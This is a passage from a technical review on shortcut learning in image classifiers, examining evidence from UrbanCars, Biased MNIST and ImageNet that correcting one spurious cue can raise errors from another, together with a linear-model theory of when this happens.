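CutMix nearly tripled the background gap while more than halving the object gap. It also widened the combined gap to 86.5 points, so the model classified only about 10% of images correctly when both cues were flipped. The background must have gained influence relative to the car, because losing the object's support cannot explain the wider combined gap. A flipped object is evidence for the wrong answer, so a model that used it less should do better when both cues are flipped.

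Li and colleagues trace the problem to CutMix assigning labels by area, so a background that fills more of the picture than the car has more influence on the label. They found the same weakness on Waterbirds, where CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%. Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, the background, so CutMix can strengthen reliance on it without removing another planted shortcut. The CutMix result on UrbanCars meets the definition of amplification but is probably a side effect of the technique itself.

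The other increases in the table are small. Cutout, AugMix and CF+F each widened one of the two individual gaps by less than a point. The combined gap also grew, by 2.2 points under Cutout and 1.0 under AugMix. Li and colleagues list CF+F among the methods that amplify a shortcut, but its main effect was a large improvement on the hardest images. It cut the combined gap from 69.2 to 19.4 points and widened the background gap by only 0.7, less than one test image would change it.

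Neither mixup nor spectral decoupling widened either individual gap. Spectral decoupling reduced the object gap to 3.6 points and roughly halved the combined gap, while the background gap barely changed. Reducing reliance on one cue therefore does not always increase errors on the other. The network may also have learned more about the car, which would compensate for relying less on the object.

### Seven planted shortcuts

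Shrestha and colleagues studied a harder case with Biased MNIST, which has seven planted cues. In one set of experiments, they gave each method labels for only one of the cues. They compared accuracy on images where a cue matched the digit with accuracy on images where it did not. The gap was larger when the methods had no labels for that cue, except for digit position, which their network could barely use.

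This shows that uncovered shortcuts persist, but not that they grow stronger. Testing that requires a comparison with standard training, using figures from the appendix. Under group upweighting, which weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group, the differences for uncovered cues rose modestly. With labels for texture type, the method reduced the difference for that cue from 30.3 to 3.8 points, but the difference for the surrounding shapes rose from 30.0 to 39.1 points, and for texture colour from 25.5 to 34.8. Across all seven choices of labelled cue, excluding position as an uncovered cue, the difference widened in 32 of 36 comparisons, and the average increase over all 36 was 3.3 points.

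That average is weak evidence of amplification. Shrestha and colleagues averaged three runs and gave no error bars. Their results for spectral decoupling suggest how much the differences can shift for other reasons. Their very small penalty left average group accuracy almost unchanged (41.3%, compared with 42.0% for standard training), but the differences for the same six cues still rose by an average of 2.6 points, and one rose by 6.8.

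Shrestha and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added labels one cue at a time. RUBi (Reduction of Unimodal Biases) trains a second branch on only the labelled shortcuts and gives more weight to images that this branch cannot classify. They labelled the colour of the surrounding shapes sixth.

| Number of labelled cues | Accuracy, shape colour matches digit | Accuracy, shape colour does not match | Average group accuracy |
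|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 68.9% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 67.7% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 24.0% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 6 (including shape colour) | 12.3% | 9.7% | 9.9% |

With five cues labelled, shape colour was the only unlabelled cue the network could easily use, and it almost completely determined the network's answers. Accuracy was 88.2% when the colour matched the digit and 1.2% when it did not. Once shape colour was labelled too, accuracy on both kinds of image was close to the 10% expected from guessing, so RUBi had suppressed one shortcut after another without getting the network to learn the digit.

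This is the clearest case in these experiments of one shortcut taking over from others, but it comes from a method that had already failed at the task. The settings may partly explain this, because Shrestha and colleagues tuned each method with labels for a single cue, the surrounding shapes, and kept those settings as they added more.

On the same data, upweighting with all seven cues labelled reached 44.0% average group accuracy, but the differences for individual cues were close to those under standard training. Seven cues with ten values each allow ten million combinations, far more than there are training images, so most groups probably contained one image or none and the weights did little to balance the data. Learning Not to Learn (LNL), which penalises internal features that reveal a labelled shortcut, kept the differences for all unlabelled cues below 20 points when it had labels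 for one cue, but its accuracy fell to chance when it had labels for two or more.

LfF, the most accurate method on Biased MNIST, narrowed the difference for every cue except position, but it widened the object gap on UrbanCars. The shortcuts match the label in 70% of images in Biased MNIST and 95% in UrbanCars. The tuning also differed. Shrestha and colleagues, who used Biased MNIST, searched for a better value for the setting that controls how strongly LfF's first network favours easy examples, while Li and colleagues kept the original value on UrbanCars.

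The researchers chose how many shortcuts to plant and how strong to make them, so these experiments cannot show how common whac-a-mole effects are in real data. Those choices can change the results considerably. When Shrestha and colleagues raised how often each cue matched the digit from 50% to 90%, every method's average group accuracy fell.

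## Shortcuts in models trained on natural images

ImageNet's shortcuts arose by accident, unlike the cues planted in UrbanCars and Biased MNIST. Li and colleagues tested whether correcting one of ImageNet's shortcuts amplifies others.

### The watermark in the carton class

Li and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, to examine the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton images. They saw that a ResNet-50 relied on the watermarked area to recognise cartons. The maps were ambiguous because the watermark usually lies on top of the carton. Li and colleagues suggest this overlap is one reason earlier researchers missed the shortcut.

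Adding a watermark to images without one gave clearer evidence. The network then correctly labelled some cartons that it had mistaken for a cradle, a paper towel or a printer. It also labelled photographs of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark as cartons, though it had classified them correctly before.

Adding a watermark to every validation image lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across the models Li and colleagues compared, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. The ResNet-50 models lost 15 to 27 points, while most vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, lost 3 to 9. The watermark also lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.1 points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes.

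Carton pictures in LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP, have similar watermarks. When Li and colleagues tested CLIP without training it further on ImageNet, adding the watermark raised its accuracy on carton images by 12 to 16 points. But the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" over all images by at most 0.03 percentage points, compared with 7.56 for the standard ResNet-50. Mistaken carton predictions therefore explain little of the 4 to 5 point drop in CLIP's overall accuracy. The watermark may have lowered accuracy by covering part of the object.

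Li and colleagues advise against deleting the watermarked images to fix the problem. Many of them come from online shops in China, so deleting them could make a model worse at recognising objects from that region.

### Correcting one of three shortcuts

Li and colleagues tested a targeted augmentation for each of three ImageNet shortcuts. They overlaid random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters to counter the watermark, redrew photographs as paintings to counter texture, and swapped backgrounds between classes. In each case they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using the altered and original images together.

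| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |

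Watermark augmentation removed most of the ImageNet-W gap and changed the texture and background gaps by at most 0.15 points. Texture and background augmentation each narrowed its target gap but raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues explain the increase by looking at the altered training images. Texture augmentation redraws the carton as a painting, which keeps the watermark's shape and sometimes makes it stand out more. Background augmentation cuts out the carton with the watermark still on it, so the watermark continues to predict the label while the background no longer does.

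The explanation is plausible, but the increase is only three images, from 15 to 18 of the 50 cartons in the validation set. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a net shift of that size would occur by chance at least a quarter of the time. Standard last-layer retraining, with no mitigation, had already reduced the carton gap from 40 to 30. Background augmentation also had opposite effects on the two watermark measures, widening the carton gap but slightly narrowing the ImageNet-W gap.

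The other ImageNet results have similar problems. Li and colleagues tested twelve existing methods with last-layer retraining and marked 28 gaps as wider than under standard training. Nineteen of these grew by less than 10%. Of the other nine, six were carton gaps that grew by two to four images, one was a background gap that rose from 5.2 to 5.9 points under AugMix, and two were gaps under EIIL. EIIL widened the ImageNet-W gap from 25.4 to 33.5 points, but it cut ordinary accuracy by almost five points, so it may have damaged the classifier more generally.

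Eleven of the twelve methods widened the background gap, but all eleven comparisons use the same baseline of 5.19 points. The original ResNet-50, before its last layer was retrained, had a gap of 5.53 points. If the baseline happened to be low, many methods would appear to amplify the shortcut when they had not. Li and colleagues report repeated runs for UrbanCars but not for ImageNet, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

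Retraining only the last layer also leaves the network's internal features unchanged. *Inference Dynamics* traced cues through networks trained mainly on planted data and reports that a cue's influence spreads beyond its original location as an image passes through the layers. Retraining the last layer may therefore change the output without removing the network's dependence on the cue.

Li and colleagues found some larger shifts when they compared networks trained end to end. A ResNet-50 trained only on painting-like images had a Stylized ImageNet gap of 4.3 points, compared with 69.0 under standard training. Its carton gap was wider (52 instead of 40), as was its background gap (7.8 instead of 5.5), but its ImageNet-W gap was narrower (17.3 instead of 26.6). These results are better evidence of a trade-off between texture and background than between texture and the watermark, though the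 network's ordinary accuracy was only 60.2%, and such a large loss of accuracy makes any gap harder to interpret. Mixup widened none of the gaps in end-to-end training.

### Comparisons between pretrained models

Differences between pretrained models are often much larger. Li and colleagues compared several models that share the ViT-B/16 vision transformer design. SWAG learned from 3.6 billion Instagram images, while MoCo v3 and MAE learned from ImageNet images without labels. Developers adapted these models to ImageNet's classes by either training a new last layer or fine-tuning the whole network.

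| Model | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.1% | 6.7 | 26 | 50.4 | 5.4 |
| SWAG, new last layer | 81.9% | 7.8 | 18 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 5.4 | 24 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| MoCo v3, new last layer | 76.7% | 16.0 | 22 | 56.9 | 7.8 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 4.6 | 24 | 47.1 | 4.5 |

With a new last layer, SWAG had less than half the ImageNet-R gap of the standard model but almost twice its background gap. Li and colleagues count this as whac-a-mole behaviour. But this is a comparison of two models that differ in their training images, labels and procedure, not a test of how mitigating one shortcut affects the others. Any of these differences could affect either gap. SWAG may do well on ImageNet-R simply because Instagram contains many drawings and cartoons.

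The two versions of SWAG share the same pretraining, but the fine-tuned version had a smaller background gap than the standard model. Pretraining on Instagram images therefore does not by itself explain the other version's larger gap, and the last training step also matters. With the larger ViT-L architecture, CLIP had narrower gaps than standard training on all five measures, with no apparent trade-off between shortcuts, although its ordinary accuracy was about three points lower.

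### Earlier trade-offs in image robustness

Researchers had already found that making a network robust to one kind of image change can make it more vulnerable to another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with random noise added. Accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on foggy images and from 44.5% to 35.8% on images with altered contrast.

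Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by the scale of visual patterns. Random noise disturbs fine detail (high spatial frequencies) more than fog does, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter broad patterns of light and dark (low frequencies). Training with noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on the broad patterns. To check this, they trained another network on images with the fine detail filtered out. It too did better than the standard network on noise (49.0%) and worse on fog (40.3%).

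The explanation does not cover every case. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with noise that matched the frequencies of fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The trade-off is also not inevitable. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on 11 of 12 kinds of corruption on ImageNet. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) later reported that adding patterns of specific frequencies to AugMix made a model less vulnerable across the whole frequency range.

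Fog and noise are not shortcuts, because they don't point to a particular wrong label. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) provides a closer parallel. It compares standard networks with 20 adversarially trained ones, which are trained to resist tiny pixel changes chosen to make them fail. The comparison covers two limits on the size of these changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, while an ℓ∞ limit restricts the largest change to any one pixel.

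On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger background gap than the standard networks, as did five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. One ℓ2 network lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class, while its standard counterpart lost 9.7%. On Waterbirds, the gap between aligned and flipped backgrounds was larger for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

Moayeri and colleagues derive the difference between the two limits in a linear model. Let X be the input features, θ their weights, Y the correct value and ε the size limit. The worst permitted change δ turns the squared error into

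max (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)².

The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, and its formula depends on the type of limit. For an ℓ2 limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a core feature and a background feature carry nearly the same signal. Putting all the weight on the core feature gives weights of 1 and 0, and a size of 1. Splitting it equally gives ½ and ½, and a size of about 0.71, so using the background makes the model harder to attack. For an ℓ∞ limit, the size is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way. Using the background then helps only if its values are larger than those of the core feature, because larger values need less weight to carry the same signal.

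This theory predicts that models will rely more on the background, not just make more errors. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by adding noise to different parts of real photographs. As the ℓ2 limit used in training grew, noise on the object lowered accuracy less relative to noise on the background. This is stronger evidence of a change in reliance than a wider accuracy gap would be. But the trade-off is between resistance to attack and reliance on the background, not between two shortcuts.

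### Recent audits of vision encoders

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time instead of making them conflict. They found that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence. If so, the large Stylized ImageNet gaps may arise partly because turning a photograph into a painting damages local shapes. The main cue also varied by field, with medical-imaging models relying more on colour and remote-sensing models more on texture.

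Other audits also support the idea that models use several shortcuts at once. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, mapped where a model appeared to use a shortcut in each image, then grouped similar maps. They found several recurring patterns with different error rates within single datasets of faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions. Averaging all the maps in a dataset would have hidden these differences. *UNBOX* (2026), which examines classifiers without access to their training data or internal workings, describes a model that recognised daisies by the surrounding vegetation. Neither study shows that correcting for one of these cues makes a model rely more on another.

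Text in images also remains a possible cue. *SwordBench* (2026) overlays words such as "church" on ImageNet photographs to test CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, three widely used image encoders. *SwordBench* suggests that DINOv2, which learned from images alone, does not learn to attend to text as the other two do. The benchmark's later tests use only combinations of word and image class that greatly reduce accuracy, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

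The most direct recent challenge to the whac-a-mole claim concerns cues that people cannot see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that encoders' outputs depend partly on how a camera took an image or how software processed it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this to the training data, where some classes tend to share particular image settings. They recompressed ImageNet to link each class to one of 22 JPEG settings. The stronger the link, the more the settings interfered with a network's object recognition.

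Stojnić and colleagues then added a linear layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings while preserving the other information in the features. This reduced sensitivity to JPEG compression and to traces the layer had not been trained to hide, such as resizing and camera model. Object recognition accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. They say this contradicts the finding by Li and colleagues that mitigating one bias amplifies others.

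The result from Stojnić and colleagues contradicts any general rule that correcting one shortcut must amplify the others. But JPEG compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so an encoder may detect them with many of the same features. Suppressing those features would weaken all three cues. A watermark and a background have much less in common. Stojnić and colleagues did not measure whether their correction changed reliance on backgrounds or watermarks, so amplification could still occur between cues that depend on different features.

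## Theory of when removing one shortcut raises other errors

Removing one shortcut can raise the errors caused by another even when the model gives the remaining shortcut no extra weight. Alavi proved this in November 2026 for a simple linear classifier and derived the exact condition for it. In the same classifier, the error rate of the worst-off group never rises as a developer mitigates more shortcuts. Both results assume that the shortcuts are independent within each class. If shortcuts are correlated or compete during training, removing one can also change how much weight the model gives the others.

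### The additive rule

Alavi's model has two equally common classes. Each example has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these cues points to one of the classes. The core feature points to the correct class with probability p, and each shortcut does so with its own probability, which is above one half in the training data. Covering a shortcut means replacing its value with a coin toss in every training example while keeping the label. This is an idealised version of targeted augmentation, such as swapping in random backgrounds.

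The strength of a cue is its log-odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)). A cue that is right half the time has a strength of 0, one that is right 90% of the time has a strength of 2.20, and one that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94. For an example whose core feature points to the correct class,

margin = s(core) + Σ s(aligned uncovered shortcuts) − Σ s(flipped uncovered shortcuts).

The trained classifier is right if the margin is positive and wrong otherwise. Covered shortcuts do not appear in the formula.

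The proof uses Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns the true log-odds of the two classes given the cues, provided a weighted sum of the cues can express them. Since the classes are equally common, the odds equal the probability of these cues in one class divided by their probability in the other. The cues are independent within each class, so this ratio is a product of one factor per cue, and its logarithm is a sum of one term per cue. A cue that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the class it points to by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which adds ln 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds. A covered cue is right half the time, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and adds 0 to the log-odds.

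Each term depends only on how often that one cue is right. Covering a shortcut therefore leaves every other weight where it was.

### How covering a shortcut changes each group

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and two shortcuts, A and B, are each right 95% of the time. The table gives the margin in each group, using the rounded strengths above.

| Flipped shortcuts | Neither covered | A covered | Both covered |
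|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.08 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| A | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| B | 2.20 | −0.74 | 2.20 |
| A and B | −3.68 | −0.74 | 2.20 |

Before any correction, the classifier correctly labels examples where only B is flipped, because the core feature and A together outweigh B. Covering A lowers the margin on these examples by 2.94, from 2.20 to −0.74, so the classifier now mislabels them. B's weight stays at 2.94 throughout.

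In general, covering an aligned shortcut lowers a group's margin by that shortcut's strength. The group goes from right to wrong exactly when its margin was positive but no larger than that strength. With two shortcuts, covering A has this effect when B is at least as strong as the core feature but weaker than the core feature and A combined.

A slightly stronger core feature would prevent the problem. If it were right 96% of the time, its strength would be 3.18, and the margin with B flipped would still be about 0.2 after covering A.

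The worst group is the one where every uncovered shortcut is flipped. Its margin is the strength of the core feature minus the strengths of all uncovered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut removes one of the subtracted strengths, so the margin always rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall. Alavi shows this also holds when the core feature is sometimes wrong at test time.

The guarantee does not extend to accuracy, because a margin can rise and still be negative. In the example, covering A raises the lowest margin from −3.68 to −0.74, but worst-group accuracy stays at 0%. The classifier also gets two groups wrong instead of one, so accuracy averaged equally over the four groups falls from 75% to 50%. This average reaches 100% only when both shortcuts are covered.

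Ordinary accuracy falls with each correction. On new data resembling the training set, where the core feature is wrong 10% of the time, it drops from 98.8% with neither shortcut covered to 95% with one covered and 90% with both. The shortcuts help predict the label in this data, and each correction discards some of that information. A developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would see the model get worse both times.

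### How many shortcuts a developer must cover

The formula for the lowest margin also implies that the classifier gets every group right once the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined. A developer can stop covering shortcuts at that point, and covering them in order from strongest to weakest reaches it with the fewest shortcuts.

Weak shortcuts matter here because their strengths add up. A shortcut that is right 60% of the time has a strength of 0.41. A core feature that is right 90% of the time can overcome five of these together (about 2.03) but not six (about 2.43). With six, the classifier would fail only on examples where all six are flipped.

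*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) is an earlier paper that also covers only some shortcuts. Its method starts from a large set of extra labels recorded for the training data, some of which describe possible shortcuts. The method identifies a small set of shortcuts that is sufficient for a robust model and uses that set in training. Zheng and Makar show in theory and in experiments that using a small set gives more efficient predictors when data are limited. The method can only select from recorded attributes, so it would not have found the ImageNet watermark without a label for it.

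Alavi's condition also assumes that the developer covers a shortcut completely. In simulations with 200 randomly chosen sets of cue strengths, accuracy changed as predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons, and 98.4% of the predicted falls in accuracy occurred. When the shortcut was randomised in only half of the training examples, 35% of the predicted falls occurred.

A partial correction can avoid a whac-a-mole effect because it leaves part of the shortcut in place. In the worked example, if half of the examples have a random A, A is right 72.5% of the time and keeps a strength of 0.97. When B is flipped, the margin is then about 0.2, so the classifier still gets the example right.

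### A check against the UrbanCars results

The published UrbanCars figures can be used to test the rule. Li and colleagues made the background and the co-occurring object independent within each class, as they are in the model. If a method makes a network ignore the object completely, accuracy on images with a flipped background cannot depend on whether the object is flipped too. The background gap should therefore equal the combined gap.

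The gap for the covered shortcut should also be a fixed fraction of the gap for the other shortcut. Let D be the difference between accuracy with an aligned background and accuracy with a flipped one. Since 95% of images in the training distribution have an aligned background, ordinary accuracy is 0.05D below the accuracy with an aligned background. The background gap is then 0.95D, and the object gap is −0.05D, which is −1/19 of the background gap. The same holds with the two shortcuts exchanged.

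Domain-independent training and SUBG fit both predictions:

| Covered shortcut | Method | Uncovered gap | Combined gap | Covered gap | Expected covered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Domain-independent | 36.1 | 35.8 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| Object | SUBG | 60.2 | 62.4 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 27.0 | 25.2 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Background | SUBG | 36.4 | 35.8 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

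The uncovered and combined gaps differ by at most 2.2 points, and the covered gaps are all within a point of the expected value. GroupDRO and DFR do not fit this pattern because their networks still partly relied on the covered shortcut.

This check shows that two methods almost completely removed reliance on the shortcut they targeted, but not that the weight of the other shortcut stayed the same. If the networks had only stopped using the object, both methods would give the same accuracy on images with a flipped background. Instead, accuracy was about 58% with domain-independent training and only 31 to 33% with SUBG. Because SUBG uses a much smaller training set, its network may have learned less about the cars or come to rely more on the background, and the gaps cannot distinguish between these explanations.

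### Tests with four and eight shortcuts

Alavi also tested the rule on deep networks, which do not necessarily combine evidence additively. The networks had to tell cats from dogs in small photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image had four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch five times for each of the 16 combinations of covered shortcuts and measured accuracy in all 16 groups.

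Standard training gave 99.2% ordinary accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. The animal was a weaker cue than any of the four shortcuts, so the theory predicts that a developer must cover all four before the model classifies every group correctly. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the combinations of each size, was 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four.

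Accuracy averaged over the 16 groups followed the same pattern. It was 51.1% under standard training, between 50.0% and 55.8% for every combination of one, two or three covered shortcuts, and 72.4% with all four covered. Covering fewer than four shortcuts mostly moved errors from some groups to others.

To test the rule for individual groups, Alavi compared each network with one that had one more shortcut covered. This gave 512 comparisons, which fall into three kinds:

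| Newly covered shortcut | Any flipped shortcut still uncovered? | Comparisons | Predicted change | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flipped | yes or no | 256 | rise | +28.1 points |
| aligned | yes | 148 | fall | −32.7 points |
| aligned | no | 108 | none | −8.5 points |

The middle row shows a large whac-a-mole effect. Across the table, 371 changes were statistically significant. In 97.6% of those, accuracy rose when the newly covered shortcut was flipped and fell when it was aligned.

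The prediction in the last row failed. No uncovered shortcut in these groups points to the wrong class, so covering an aligned one should have made no difference. But the rule assumes that the core feature points to the correct class, and in many small photographs the network could not recognise the animal and had relied on aligned shortcuts to classify the image correctly. Most of the loss came from covering the last remaining shortcut, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 points in the other comparisons in this row. These errors occurred because the network lost its only good evidence about animals it recognised poorly, not because of another shortcut.

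The evidence from different shortcuts added up almost exactly as the theory assumes. For each image, Alavi measured how much flipping each shortcut alone changed the network's score, then added these changes to predict accuracy with several flipped at once. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across groups and networks.

A larger version of the experiment added four shortcuts to the original four: a second corner patch, a central dot, a short stripe and a small checkerboard texture. Covering only the original four lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% in the 15 groups where only new shortcuts were flipped. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none improved. In each of the other four groups, only one new shortcut was flipped, and the three that remained aligned could still outweigh it.

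Training the network to ignore four shortcuts did not make it ignore shortcuts in general. Covering all eight raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 68.6%. The experiments deliberately made the shortcuts easy to learn and the animals hard, so the effect is about as strong as it could be.

### Waterbirds with a watermark

Alavi ran a more realistic test on photographs of birds, rebuilding Waterbirds with a translucent stock-photo watermark as a second shortcut. The watermark matched the class in 90% of training images, and the background matched it in 95%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it already recognised birds well. The table gives its accuracy in each group, averaged over five runs.

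| Covered | Neither flipped | Background flipped | Watermark flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy on images with a flipped watermark by 3.8 points, and covering the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a flipped background by 5.7 points. Accuracy on images with both flipped rose at every step, and these gains were much larger than the losses on other images.

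The equality tested on UrbanCars also holds here. With the background covered, accuracy with a flipped watermark was 93.5% whichever background the image had. With the watermark covered, accuracy with a flipped background was 86.2% or 85.8%, depending on the watermark.

The theory correctly predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. Alavi measured each cue's average strength in the standard network and put the values into the rule. The bird's strength was about 4.7 and the two shortcuts' combined strength was about 3.5, so the rule predicts that every group will be classified correctly both before and after each correction. The errors came from unusual images, such as those where the bird gave much weaker evidence than average. A developer therefore cannot tell from average strengths alone whether a correction will reduce accuracy, and needs to know how the evidence varies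 from image to image.

The experiment also suggests that whac-a-mole losses are smaller when a network recognises the core feature well. The largest loss in the table is under 6 points, compared with an average of 32.7 points in the cat and dog experiment. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of shortcuts, but the theory predicts the same pattern.

### Rescaled weights

The additive rule leaves the remaining weights unchanged because the training data are noisy and unlimited and the cues are independent. If the uncovered cues are always right in training, logistic regression has no finite best weights. Gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, but their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Alavi shows that the additive rule still holds in this case, except that a cue's strength is the square of its size in the input.

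In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature has size 1 and three shortcuts have sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives strengths of 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. When the two weaker shortcuts are flipped, the classifier is right, because 1 + 0.81 is more than 0.64 + 0.49. Covering the strongest shortcut then makes it wrong, because 1 is less than 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13.

Relative to the overall size of the weights, the weight on the second shortcut rises from 0.467 to 0.548. The core feature's weight rises by the same factor, about 1.17, so the balance between them is unchanged. To show that a network relies more on a shortcut, a study therefore needs to measure the core feature too.

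Multiplying every weight by the same positive number cannot change which class a linear classifier picks, but it can change a numerical prediction. Suppose a regression model must predict a value of 1 or −1 from a core feature and two shortcuts, all three of which equal the correct value in every training example. Many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest sum of squares gives each cue a weight of ⅓. If the developer deletes one shortcut, the other two cues get ½ each. Now take an example whose correct value is 1, where the remaining shortcut is flipped to −1 and the other two cues are correct. The model predicts ⅓ before the deletion and 0 after it, so the squared error rises from 0.44 to 1.

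In *Removing spurious features can hurt accuracy and affect groups disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2021) studied feature removal in regression. According to Alavi's summary, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy and harm some groups more than others.

### Correlated shortcuts

Shortcuts in real data often occur together, as a beach and a surfboard do. Removing one can then make the model depend more on the other.

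In this example, the 90% core feature appears with two shortcuts, A and B, correlated as in the earlier variation on UrbanCars. Both match the label in 92.5% of examples, only A in 2.5%, only B in 2.5%, and neither in 2.5%. When A and B agree, they provide log-odds of ln(92.5/2.5) = 3.6, less than the 5.9 from two independent shortcuts, because the second mostly repeats the first. When they disagree, they cancel. Logistic regression therefore gives each a weight of 1.8.

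The effect of a correction now depends on how the developer makes it. Editing replaces A with a coin toss in every example. Rebalancing leaves the examples unchanged but reweights them until A no longer predicts the label.

| Training | Weight of A | Weight of B | Margin, only B flipped | Margin, both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| A edited | 0 | 2.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
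| A rebalanced | −1.1 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

Editing raises B's weight from 1.8 to 2.9. B still matches the label 95% of the time, and A no longer provides the same information, so the model relies on B alone for it. The core feature's weight does not change, so the model has shifted toward B rather than scaling up all its weights.

Rebalancing leaves B's weight unchanged but makes A's negative, because A still carries information about B. When B points to a class, it is weaker evidence for that class if A agrees than if A disagrees, so the model uses A to discount it. When only B is flipped, A points to the correct class, and its negative weight lowers that class's score. Rebalancing and editing therefore cause the same new error in different ways. When both shortcuts are flipped, however, the model is right after rebalancing but not after editing.

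The guarantee for the worst group still holds in part. If a model learns the exact odds and the developer covers A by editing, the lowest margin over all groups cannot fall, because averaging over A's values cannot produce stronger evidence for the wrong class than the most misleading value already gave.

UrbanCars cannot show increases in weight of this kind, because its shortcuts are independent by design.

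### Competition during training

The order in which a network learns cues can also affect how much it learns about each one. In logistic regression and most classifiers, a training example changes the weights less as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. With two classes, the size of the change is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m is the current margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, a reduction of about 75 times. If a network quickly learns one shortcut and reaches large margins on most images, it then learns little about any other cue from those images.

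This effect is called gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) formalized it in *Gradient Starvation* and proposed spectral decoupling as a remedy. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) described an extreme case in which networks used only the simplest cue and ignored more complex ones that also predicted the label.

Removing the dominant shortcut restores the training signal for every other cue, including the core feature and any remaining shortcuts. A shortcut that is easier to learn than the core feature is likely to gain first. With noisy data and enough training, logistic regression would still converge to the weights in the additive rule, whatever it learned first. Competition between cues matters for networks that stop training earlier or fit their training data perfectly.

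In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed why linear networks learn shortcuts early when trained with squared error on clustered data. The error along each direction in the data shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is larger for directions pointing towards big clusters. In a biased dataset, the big clusters are the examples whose shortcut matches their label, so the network learns the shortcut first.

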